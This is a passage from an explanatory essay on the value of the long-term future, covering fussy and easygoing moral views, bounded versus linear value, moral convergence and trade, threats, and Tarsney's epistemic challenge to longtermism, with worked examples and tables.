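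The factors are also unlikely to be independent. A society that thinks carefully about population ethics will probably think carefully about digital minds too, and a careless dictator could get everything wrong at once. If all five factors were always equal, the expected value would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, even though each factor's average stays the same. Moorhouse notes in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that making the factors more correlated could raise the expected value of the future dramatically.

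The model leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. Suppose that one factor, such as the welfare of digital minds, can be anything from −1 to 1. Half of all futures are then bad, and the expected value is zero. Improving the other factors can also do harm. If digital minds are miserable, for example, making civilisation larger makes things worse. We can't let every factor go negative, though, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive one, and a future with two moral disasters would count as good. Moorhouse explained in April 2026, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or not worth attention.

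Carl Shulman objected that the model undermines the case for trying to fix anything. If the value of the future is the product of a great many factors, people who correct one will still get most of the others wrong. Shulman would therefore focus more on worlds where things tend to go right, and try to prevent disasters there, such as a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replied that the value of fixing one factor depends on how many there are. Raising one from an average of 0.5 to a certain 1 always doubles the expected value, but that adds about 0.03 with five factors and less than 10^−30 with a hundred.

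### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few futures are mostly great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many are. They count a view as fussy if fewer than about 1 per cent of the futures that might follow survival would be mostly great, assuming people tried no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. Whether people will try harder, or reach a better result through trade, is a separate question.

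The clearest fussy views are linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Classical utilitarianism is the standard example. Forethought estimates that humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, with some 10^22 stars. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To be mostly great on this view, a future has to use at least half of the resources within reach, and use them almost as well as possible.

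On linear views, even a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia around a single star. Many people can't accept this. We can avoid it by supposing that value has an upper bound, so that adding more good things makes less and less difference as a world gets better. If the bound is low enough, common-sense utopia might already have most of the value that any future could have.

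But if the bound applies to the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, everything humanity could ever do may be a tiny addition to what already exists. A curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so the view would then be linear in practice. A universe-wide bound would also make the best policy today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls absurd.

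A view is easygoing only if the bound applies just to the difference that humanity makes. But on such a view, one option can be better than another even if the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness in the universe. We also have to decide how good and bad things combine. We could add up the good and the bad separately and apply the bound to each total, or we could subtract the bad from the good and apply the bound to the result.

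Suppose that common-sense utopia around one star gets 60 per cent of the way to the upper bound, a score of 0.6, and that an equal amount of bad things scores −0.6. The table compares this utopia with a civilisation that has filled 10^22 star systems with good things, except for one that is full of suffering. In the last row, slightly fewer than half of the star systems are full of suffering, and the good exceeds the bad by one star system's worth. All scores are approximate.

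| Future | Linear | Bounded, good and bad counted apart | Bounded, good and bad counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good star system, nothing bad | 10^−22 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nearly all star systems good, one bad | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Good barely outweighs bad everywhere | 10^−22 | 0 | 0.6 |

If we count good and bad separately, one bad star system in 10^22 is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. The same proportion of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. On this view, a single star system with nothing bad in it would be better than a flourishing universe with one terrible part. The view is therefore extremely fussy, but about suffering rather than scale.

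The figure of one in 10^22 comes from assuming that a single star system is enough to get more than halfway to the bound. If we raised the bound so that it took a million star systems to get halfway, the future could contain far more suffering and still be mostly great, but common-sense utopia around one star would be worth only about a millionth. The higher the bound, the more the view resembles a linear one, and the less reason people have to adopt it.

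Only the view that counts good and bad together is clearly easygoing, and the last row of the table shows its flaw. Under this view, a universe is mostly great even if trillions of worlds are full of agony, as long as slightly more are full of joy. If the balance shifted by one star system, the future would be worth no more than extinction.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested getting around this by multiplying people's average welfare by a function of population size that gradually levels off. One more happy galaxy would then barely change the total. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But MacAskill thought it would still have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look good in expectation.

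That danger affects most views on which value has an upper bound but no lower bound. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that badness can't plausibly have a lower bound, using the example of a hell in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. Suppose we could take a gamble that would either end this hell painlessly or make it ten times larger. If ten times as much agony is ten times as bad, we should gamble only if the chance of ending the hell is above 90 per cent. If badness had a lower bound that the first hell had nearly reached, a very small chance would justify the gamble, which seems reckless.

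If there is no limit on how bad the future can be but a low limit on how good it can be, the worst feasible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a one-in-10^22 chance of that worst future would then make human survival bad in expectation. Very few people drawn to common-sense utopia would want to accept that conclusion.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find serious problems with each easygoing view they consider, and conclude that such views are possible but implausible. But linear views are also hard to accept, which is why people looked for a bound. So it seems too quick to rule out easygoing views because of their odd consequences. Every precise theory about futures this large may have consequences that hardly anyone can believe.

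### If we don't know which view is right

Averaging the scores that different moral views give common-sense utopia assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. Forethought argues that we have no good reason to assume this. For example, suppose we think a linear view and two bounded views are equally likely, and they score common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so under this assumption common-sense utopia is just barely mostly great.

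In the early twentieth century, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this meant that the best feasible future was over a billion times better than it had seemed. If we still score that future as 1, we have to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in every decision about something of a fixed size, such as saving a village. It would be strange for a discovery about distant galaxies to change how much weight the view gets in such decisions.

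Other ways of putting the views on a common scale give different results. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of eutopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The cautious plan comes out far ahead under one method, nearly equal under another and far behind under a third. They think the more plausible methods give linear views more influence over choices among good futures.

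That conclusion needs some caution, because if we give more influence to views on which more is at stake, we also have to consider even more extreme views, on which the best futures are thousands or billions of times better still. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that we would rarely be confident enough to rule these views out, so our conclusions would depend entirely on the most extreme ones, and the expected value might not be finite.

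### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

On a linear view, a civilisation could settle every galaxy and still lose most of the possible value by using its resources on the wrong things. How much it loses depends on how much more valuable the best uses are than ordinary ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. For a hedonist, it might be the computer that generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. The paper then considers "Extremity of the Best", which is roughly the claim that near-best uses of resources are, on average, more than a thousand times as valuable as the other good uses that future people are likely to choose.

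Some people's experiences suggest that life might be able to get far better than it usually is. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In a preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Human brains are also much alike, and they didn't evolve to make us happy. An animal can lose everything in a minute if a predator kills it, but it can't gain nearly as much in that time, which may explain why terrible pain is so much easier to cause than rapture. Other kinds of mind might be capable of joys as intense as our worst pains.

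Other evidence points the opposite way. Sensations such as brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasant feelings may behave similarly. Most people also seem unwilling to gamble for extreme bliss. Someone could be offered either ten years as good as the best moments of their life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of nothing much. The three days would be worth more if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as those moments. Few people find it obvious that the three days are worth more, although we may be bad at imagining such an experience.

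The paper also argues that although nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, it doesn't follow that nearly all the arrangements people are likely to make are worthless. Car factories produce cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of steel and rubber is a car. This is a problem for *No Easy Eutopia*, where Moorhouse and MacAskill support the view that the best uses of resources are far better than the rest by noting in a footnote that most possible uses have essentially no value.

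*Beyond Existential Risk* ends up agnostic about Extremity of the Best. Even if that claim is false, common-sense utopia could still fall short of a mostly-great future on a linear view. If ordinary uses of resources were a third as good as the best ones, a civilisation that filled the universe with them would be worth about 0.33, which is still less than half. But that is far more than 0.001. Anyone who expects a well-run, expanding civilisation to achieve almost none of its potential value needs Extremity of the Best to be true, and the evidence for it is thin.

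### Three objections

Some of these conclusions depend on giving great weight to size. On a linear view, common-sense utopia scores so badly mainly because it is small, and the one-in-10^22 result depends on a civilisation with 10^22 stars. But several of the possible mistakes have nothing to do with size. An objective-list theorist might consider a single planet of happiness machines nearly worthless, and a planet whose comfort depended on owning other minds might be gravely unjust.

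In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse accepts that some easygoing positions are coherent. Someone might need only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant. Others might trust future people to discover what is valuable, or expect to get what they want by giving up little in trade. He thinks these positions are less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

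Hardly anyone would gamble a wonderful world on the chance of a better one. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply, in a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia*, that someone can hope for the gamble without thinking it right to take it, because it may be very wrong to risk other people's lives, however good the prize. This answers people who object only to imposing the risk. It doesn't answer people who would still rather learn that they faced a certain common-sense utopia than the gamble, even if nobody were to blame for either. Given how Moorhouse and MacAskill define value, those people hold a more easygoing view, and only the arguments about scale, suffering and moral error could change their minds.

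A tiny fraction of the best feasible future could still be excellent. Moorhouse agrees, and said in April 2026 that scoring futures as fractions of the best has a ["missing mood"]. A future scoring 0.00001 may sound barren, but our own world without harm or pain might score no higher. The joy, freedom and discovery in such a future would be real, and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. On a linear scale, common-sense utopia and a comfortable tyranny around the same star would both round to zero, but the hundred billion people living there would have good reason to care which one they lived in.

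## Would a surviving civilisation find its own way to a good future?

Survival would be almost enough if surviving civilisations tend to keep improving until they have little left to gain. Bostrom suggested this in 2013, in an emailed reply to Beckstead's argument that preventing existential catastrophe may not be the best way to improve the far future. He described the thought that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal ...". Their trajectories would get ever closer to the best possible one, even if they started far below it.

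Beckstead agreed that this was a key question. Advanced civilisations could settle into many different conditions, some much better than others, or nearly all those that last might end up close to the best. If the best feasible future is worth 100 and the future given survival is worth 95, improving the trajectory can add at most 5 points, but it could add up to 90 if the future given survival is worth only 10. Beckstead thought that unless we are highly confident that lasting civilisations would converge on a near-best future, the size of the future alone can't show that preventing catastrophe matters more than other trajectory changes.

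Even if few possible futures are nearly as good as the best one, people could still be likely to reach one of them. Car factories reliably produce cars, and wings evolved more than once without anybody trying to make them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill look for something that could similarly steer a civilisation towards such a future, and doubt that we can count on it.

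### How strong is the pull?

*Beyond Existential Risk* compares Bostrom's idea to gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or crashes; otherwise it escapes. Likewise, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, while a worse one might drift towards zero.

The paper's main counterexample is an immortal dictator who holds all the power in the world. Society's future then depends on what he wants. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or he might avoid learning it because he suspected it would change his mind. In his summary of *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people think that even a world under one ruler would have quite a good chance of a near-best future.

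The example of the dictator refutes only the strongest version of the idea. Bostrom wrote of "many sufficiently good" civilisations, and a dictatorship may not be good enough to qualify. We then need to know what makes a civilisation good enough, and whether survivors would usually meet that standard. Civilisations could also be strongly drawn towards a bad future, such as one shaped by ruthless competition.

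### Agreement and progress so far

Convergence would produce a near-best future only if most people with power agreed about what is good, were right about it, and cared enough to act. They would also have to want whatever turns out to be best, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. Someone who would keep campaigning against poverty even if she learned that something else mattered more wants a particular good thing rather than whatever is best.

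People already agree on a lot, which gives some reason for hope. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disagreements are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences.

However, health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them without sharing any ultimate aims. Hedonists and their critics can agree about curing diseases and still disagree about happiness machines. People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when it was under heavy pressure from the United States government and its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

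Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that further reflection would drive people's views apart. Two walkers who leave the same spot must be close together after 10 metres, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. In a footnote, Forethought models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart. That result depends on treating reflection as random. If something guides moral thinkers towards the same view, as a compass can guide walkers to the same place, they could set out in different directions and still converge. Whether moral thinkers have such a guide is disputed.

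Moral progress is the other hopeful sign. Over the last few centuries, many countries have abolished slavery, extended the vote and given women more rights. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed strange 200 years ago. If people changed their views because they became wiser and better educated, their descendants might continue in the same direction.

But we judge this progress by values that the same history gave us. Forethought illustrates this with an image from Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends standing along a beach at sunset each see a line of light on the water pointing straight at them. The trend may also have other, less hopeful explanations. Liberal values may owe their success to who happened to industrialize first and who won the Second World War. Or they may suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case the trend could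 stop when AI does the work. The philosophy paper *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a historical tendency towards agreement isn't enough to defend the existence of moral truths, and that anyone who appeals to it needs an actual history of how morality developed.

Values may not be converging at all. Forethought cites a study by Jackson and Medvedev, which found that Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the last 40 years on questions such as divorce and homosexuality. Moorhouse and MacAskill hadn't vetted the study, and any such result depends on which values researchers compare.

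The best reason for doubt is that much past progress came from people who persuaded others, protested, went on strike and built movements on their own behalf. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will never exist because others chose not to create them. Companies could train digital minds to enjoy servitude and never complain. If future injustices mostly affect beings like these, the method that worked best in the past won't help.

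### Advice from superintelligent AI

People may disagree about ethics mainly because it is too hard for them. Bostrom once compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely managing it at all. AI advisers might be far better at ethics. They could correct factual mistakes, point out contradictions, and let each person explore what they would think after millions of years of reflection, from many different starting points.

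Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI will probably become better than any human at ethical reasoning, but they doubt that people will ask it whether their own values are wrong. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them only how to carry out their plans. Someone with superintelligent advice might likewise ask how best to serve her religion, her nation or herself.

Other people might get the advice and reject it. Many people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would conclude that their partner's interests deserve no special weight. An adviser could try to explain the reasoning step by step, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

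People who sincerely want to do whatever is best are more likely to agree. They would have good reason to pool their evidence, and two people who trust each other's reasoning should find it hard to keep disagreeing. But evidence reliably leads people to agree only if they start with similar ideas about what counts in favour of a moral view. And if few people want to do whatever is best, their agreement won't determine how everyone else uses their own resources.

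### What would people do with enormous wealth?

Another hopeful argument is that people will spend more on others as they get richer, even if they don't become any nicer. Most people want things for themselves and also care a little about making the world better. A second house is less useful than the first, and a tenth is hardly useful at all, but saving a second life is about as good as saving the first. Once people run out of worthwhile things to buy for themselves, we should therefore expect them to spend the rest on others.

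Economists can write this as a utility function, which describes how much someone wants different combinations of things:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. The function f is concave, so each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while g is roughly a straight line.

Suppose someone's utility is √x + 0.001y, where x is the dollars she spends on herself and y is the dollars she gives to moral aims. An extra dollar spent on herself adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.001 when x reaches 250,000, so she keees everything up to that point and gives away the rest. With an income of $100,000 she gives nothing, with $1 million she gives 75 per cent, and with $1 billion she gives 99.975 per cent. If she cared a tenth as much about moral aims, she would keep the first $25 million, but she would still give away 97.5 per cent of a billion. After enough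 economic growth, almost all her spending would go to moral aims even if she cared about them only slightly.

By this argument, very rich people will spend most of their money on whatever they don't tire of, which need not be anything moral. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as a hobby. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds the desire for status. One person who wants to be the richest alive can stop once he is, but if many people want this, they will compete without limit. Others might have mistaken moral aims that they can never satisfy, such as building ever more temples to a god who doesn't exist.

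Giving by today's billionaires offers a rough test. They own about $16 trillion in total, so with a real return of 5 per cent they could spend about $800 billion a year without touching their capital. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 per cent of that potential income. The estimate assumes that billionaires' share of giving by people worth more than $30 million matches their share of that group's wealth, which is roughly a quarter. The whole group gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022.

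Billionaires' giving is weak evidence against the abundance argument. They probably reinvest most of their income, and Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. Some of what they reinvest may go to charity later. Still, billionaires met their ordinary needs long ago, and most haven't devoted their wealth to other people's welfare. They could also find many more ways to spend money on themselves if technology let them live for millennia or make copies of themselves.

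Altruists might instead come to own more of the world over time. Someone who cares equally about people in every century has more reason to save, and savings grow. In the earlier example, a driven society that grew slightly faster than a leisurely one ended up with nearly everything, and patient altruists could gain on everyone else in the same way. If altruists start with 1 per cent of all wealth and their wealth grows 1 percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, they will own half of all wealth after about 460 years.

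The same process would reward anyone patient, including a fanatic or someone saving for their own next thousand years of life. An early lock-in could also settle who owns what long before those 460 years have passed.

### Whether or not there is a moral truth

In their main argument against convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two opposing views of what morality is. According to moral realism, some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If so, people and their AI advisers could discover moral truths much as they discover facts about physics. But because those truths wouldn't depend on what we want, they might require things that hardly anyone wants.

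Philosophers disagree about whether believing something is right makes a person want to do it. If it does, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning too much about what is right, just as some people would rather not hear how much they should give to charity. If it doesn't, everyone might learn what is right and carry on as before, like people who agree they should give more but don't.

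Antirealists think there is no moral truth of this kind. On a simple version of this view, one future is better than another for me if and only if I prefer it. Other people prefer different things, so society can't converge on what all of us want. On a more careful version, the better future is the one I would prefer after thinking about it in an ideal way. But if we each decide for ourselves which way of thinking is ideal, there is little reason to expect us to end up with the same preferences.

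Even two people who both become classical utilitarians might disagree widely about which future is best. They would have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant, including kinds that no one has had yet, and on which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if nothing about the experiences themselves settles the question, expecting the two to agree is like expecting them to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

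Some readers replied that, after reflecting, they would still want other people to get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to a six-year-old who is sure that he and his classmate will be best friends forever. But people with easygoing views don't need everyone else to agree with them, so the argument is strongest for people whose ideals are both demanding and precise.

If the target is very narrow, shared human nature isn't specific enough to lead everyone to it. Either something about the world would draw almost any thoughtful mind to the same views, or humans would end up disagreeing with one another. This makes it harder to defend the common view that humans would eventually agree with one another but not with aliens or AI.

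People who simply want good lives for themselves would create many parts of a near-best future without aiming at one, such as health, comfort and knowledge. Adam Smith pointed out that we don't owe our dinner to the benevolence of the butcher or the baker, and humanity has become vastly richer although hardly anyone was trying to enrich it. But self-interest might not be enough for a near-best future. People who don't yet exist can't pay anyone to create them, and a company might profit from digital servants with bad lives. People who value knowledge only because it is useful would also pursue less of it than people who love it for its own sake.

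### Trading between moral views

People who never agree might still make deals, which Forethought considers the most likely route to a near-best future. Suppose most people have common-sense values and want a free, happy society of moderate size, while a minority of total utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. The majority would get nearly everything they wanted, and the utilitarians would lose only one galaxy out of about 20 billion.

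In moral trade, people exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. Someone who hates littering might start recycling if a keen recycler promised to stop dropping litter. Such deals are rare today, partly because they take effort to arrange and it is hard to check that people keep their word. Superintelligent AI could search for deals on everyone's behalf and enforce the contracts.

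Trade works best between people who want different things. One group may care about nearby stars and another about distant ones, or one may want results soon while another is happy to wait. Sometimes the same resources can serve two ideals. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

Trade works much less well if both sides always want more of the same resources. Suppose two groups each want to fill the universe with the best possible experience, but they disagree about which experience that is. Each might regard the other's choice as nearly worthless. If they have equal power, they may take half each, and a group with 1 per cent of the power may get about 1 per cent of what it wants. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two believers who want to devote the galaxies to worshipping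 different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Much then depends on how many people with unlimited wants hold the right values. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common in that group as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist with the right values, they would make up about 1 per cent of those competing for distant galaxies. Nobody has data on this, and people who now have modest wants might develop unlimited ones as they get richer.

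Political arrangements could also prevent good trades. A dictator has nobody to trade with, and a small ruling group may include nobody with the right values. A majority might ban what a minority values most.

### When everyone cares a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives more reason for hope about people with unlimited wants. Suppose that a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with copies of himself, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values copies of himself a thousand times as much as the same amount of flourishing. Acting alone, each would make copies. But if they all agreed to create flourishing civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much, and so be a thousand times better off by his own standards.

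An ordinary deal between two such people can at most double what each gets. The gains here are larger because everybody pays for the same thing. The essay also works through an example in which total wealth is $100 trillion and each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g

where x is what the person spends on basic needs, y is spending on copies of himself, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

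| Who owns the wealth | Basic needs | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If 10 billion people act together and each gives a dollar to the shared good, it receives 10 billion dollars. That is worth 0.05 to each person, twice the 0.025 they would get from spending another dollar on copies. But the result can change abruptly. With only 4 billion people, giving a dollar would be worth 0.02 to each person, less than spending it on copies, so they would spend nothing on the shared good even if they coordinated perfectly.

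Each person would do better still if everyone else paid for the shared good while he kept making copies. A contract that required everyone to join would collapse as soon as one person refused. If 90 per cent were enough, everyone could hope to be among the 10 per cent who didn't join. People might even alter their minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

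Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a more speculative way around the problem. If the universe contains huge numbers of beings who reason as we do, someone who chooses the shared good gains evidence that the others will too. Even a dictator might then have a reason to contribute to it. He would have to believe that these beings exist and that the evidence his choice gives about theirs should guide what he does. Many philosophers dispute the second belief.

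How much cooperation achieves also depends on what people want. People today seem to give away a fairly fixed share of their money, and they rarely give more when they learn that a charity does enormous good per dollar. If future people are like this, making a shared good cheaper won't lead them to spend more on it. People might also cooperate on the wrong goal. A nationalist who values his nation's benefit 100 times as much as humanity's would rather work with a billion fellow nationals to benefit their nation than with 10 billion people of every nation to benefit humanity. Other groups might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave most of space empty.

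### Threats

Anyone who cares a great deal about something can also be blackmailed. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she uses them for things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice. Unlike trade, which makes both sides better off by their own standards, a threat can leave its victim much worse off.

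Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources went to making whatever the victims most dreaded. If a bad use of resources is as bad as a good use is good, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 out of 100. If a bad use is 100 times as bad, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than extinction.

The table gives Forethought's rough judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future under the main kinds of moral view.

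| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value levels off, good and bad counted together, similar weight | Likely | Likely |
| Value levels off, good and bad counted together, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Value levels off, good and bad counted apart | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Value keeps rising with resources, similar weight | Uncertain | Uncertain |
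| Value keeps rising with resources, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Uncertain |

Laws against blackmail might help, but today's laws don't cover every threat of this kind, and it is hard to say when a hard bargain becomes a threat. Decent people may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Little public research exists on the problem, partly because explaining how threats work could encourage people to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied it closely, so their judgements in the table are quite uncertain.

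### Dividing up the universe

If no single view wins, different groups may each get a share of space and use it as they choose. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as one of the best reasons to doubt that the future will be either nearly worthless or nearly perfect. Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other, the future's value could fall anywhere between those extremes, depending on how much space goes to people who choose that use. Individuals could also split their resources between selfish and moral ends.

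Suppose that each group has a 10 per cent chance of using its share in the best way, and otherwise produces almost nothing of value. If one group owns everything, the future is worth either 100, the most possible, or about 0. If ten groups have equal shares and choose independently, there is a 35 per cent chance that all of them fail, and if any succeed, the future is most likely worth 10 or 20. With a thousand groups, the future would almost certainly be worth between 7 and 13. The average is 10 in every case, but dividing the resources makes both the best and the worst outcomes less likely.

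The groups might not be independent. If they all relied on the same AI advisers or came from the same culture, they could all make the same mistake. If value levels off quickly, one group's success alone might make the whole future nearly as good as possible, provided none of the others produced anything terrible.

If resources are divided, small improvements become possible. Giving another 1 per cent of space to people who would use it well adds about one point out of 100, even if it prevents no catastrophe. But with a thousand groups, guaranteeing that one succeeds adds less than a tenth of a point, so making a large difference would require influencing many groups or changing how they divide the resources.

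### How good should we expect the future to be?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the value of the future, if civilisation survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade later moved him closer to 10 per cent, and after analysing them in more depth he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. In his summary, he adds the "big caveat" that he is setting aside risks of astronomical suffering, which could lower the figure.

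These numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed other civilisations after they developed advanced AI and none of the arguments produces a figure by itself. The supplement *The Basic Case for Better Futures* tries values from 1 to 50 per cent. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* points out that a 10 per cent chance of flourishing could mean either that the outcome is still open and depends on what people do, or that we are 90 per cent sure civilisation is effectively doomed to fall short and 10 per cent sure it is fairly certain to flourish whatever anyone does.

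MacAskill's estimate is a stronger claim than it sounds. If we leave out futures worse than extinction, an average value of 10 out of 100 means that the chance of a future worth 90 or more is at most about 11 per cent, and an average of 5 lowers that limit to about 6 per cent. People who give convergence a one-in-three chance of succeeding must therefore expect much more value from survival than he does.

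People who expect a surviving civilisation to find its own way to a good future have a reasonable case. It might have millions of years and far better minds than ours, so it wouldn't need to get everything right the first time. A mistake would last only if people kept failing to notice it, didn't care about it, or couldn't correct it. If there is a moral truth, superintelligent AI may be very good at finding it, and people who care only slightly could still agree to fund what the AI recommends. Value may also level off sooner than Moorhouse and MacAskill think. In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, an online discussion that Toby Tremlett hosted in March 2025, MacAskill himself said that the easiest way for a near-best future to be very likely after survival is for value to have an upper limit. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, said in the same discussion that how much of the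 best future we will get by default is among the field's biggest disagreements.

Fairly small differences of opinion can produce very different estimates. Suppose a future worth 90 requires three things: powerful people can find out what is best, enough of them care or trade well enough to bring it about, and nothing stops them. All other surviving futures are worth 2 on average. Someone who gives each condition a 40 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should expect a value of about 8, which is within MacAskill's range, while someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance should expect about 32. We cannot tell from the history of moral progress or the behaviour of billionaires which of them is closer to the truth.

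## Can choices made during the transition shape the very long run?

Even if a surviving civilisation won't find its own way to a good future, people alive today may be unable to do much about it. A reform that succeeds this century might collapse in the next, or someone else might have made the same reform fifty years later. Either way, the world eventually ends up about as good as it would have been without the reformers, which writers on the long-term future call "washing out". Many people who expect this make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. They conclude that we should prevent extinction and leave the quality of the future to the people who will live in it.

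### How quickly would the effects have to fade?

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* quantifies this worry. Longtermism is the view that what we should do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. The challenge is that although the far future may be enormous, our ability to predict our effects on it may shrink faster than its importance grows as we look further ahead.

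In Tarsney's example, a philanthropist has $1 million to spend. A public health programme would save about 333 lives, which Tarsney counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. The money could instead go to preventing extinction, for which Tarsney makes a deliberately pessimistic assumption: if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of surviving those years would rise by only 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10^−14.

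Later events can cancel the benefit. A catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and built a civilisation in its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the philanthropist's money saved humanity. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they strike at a constant average rate, r, per year:

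expected value = p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, and v(t) is the value that civilisation produces in year t, counting from a thousand years from now. The last factor, e^(−rt), is the chance that no nullifying event has happened by year t. If humanity stays on Earth, v(t) is constant. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, v(t) grows roughly with the cube of time, so an effect that lasts ten times longer can be ten thousand times more valuable.

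The table gives Tarsney's results for the extinction project, rounded, on a scale where the public health programme is worth 1.

| Average time between nullifying events | Value if humanity settles space | Value if it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

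If humanity settles space, the extinction project comes out ahead as long as nullifying events happen less than about once every 7,400 years on average (r below about 0.000135). If it doesn't, they must happen less than once every 80 million years. Tarsney thinks the true rate could well meet the first condition but finds the second extremely demanding.

Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for the project to prevent extinction. Suppose someone thinks space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and, if it does happen, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one event per million years or lower. On Tarsney's figures, the project is then worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programme. But almost all of that value depends on a one-in-a-million scenario, and even then the money has only a tiny chance of making any difference. Tarsney accepts that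 some people will reasonably refuse to act on such small probabilities.

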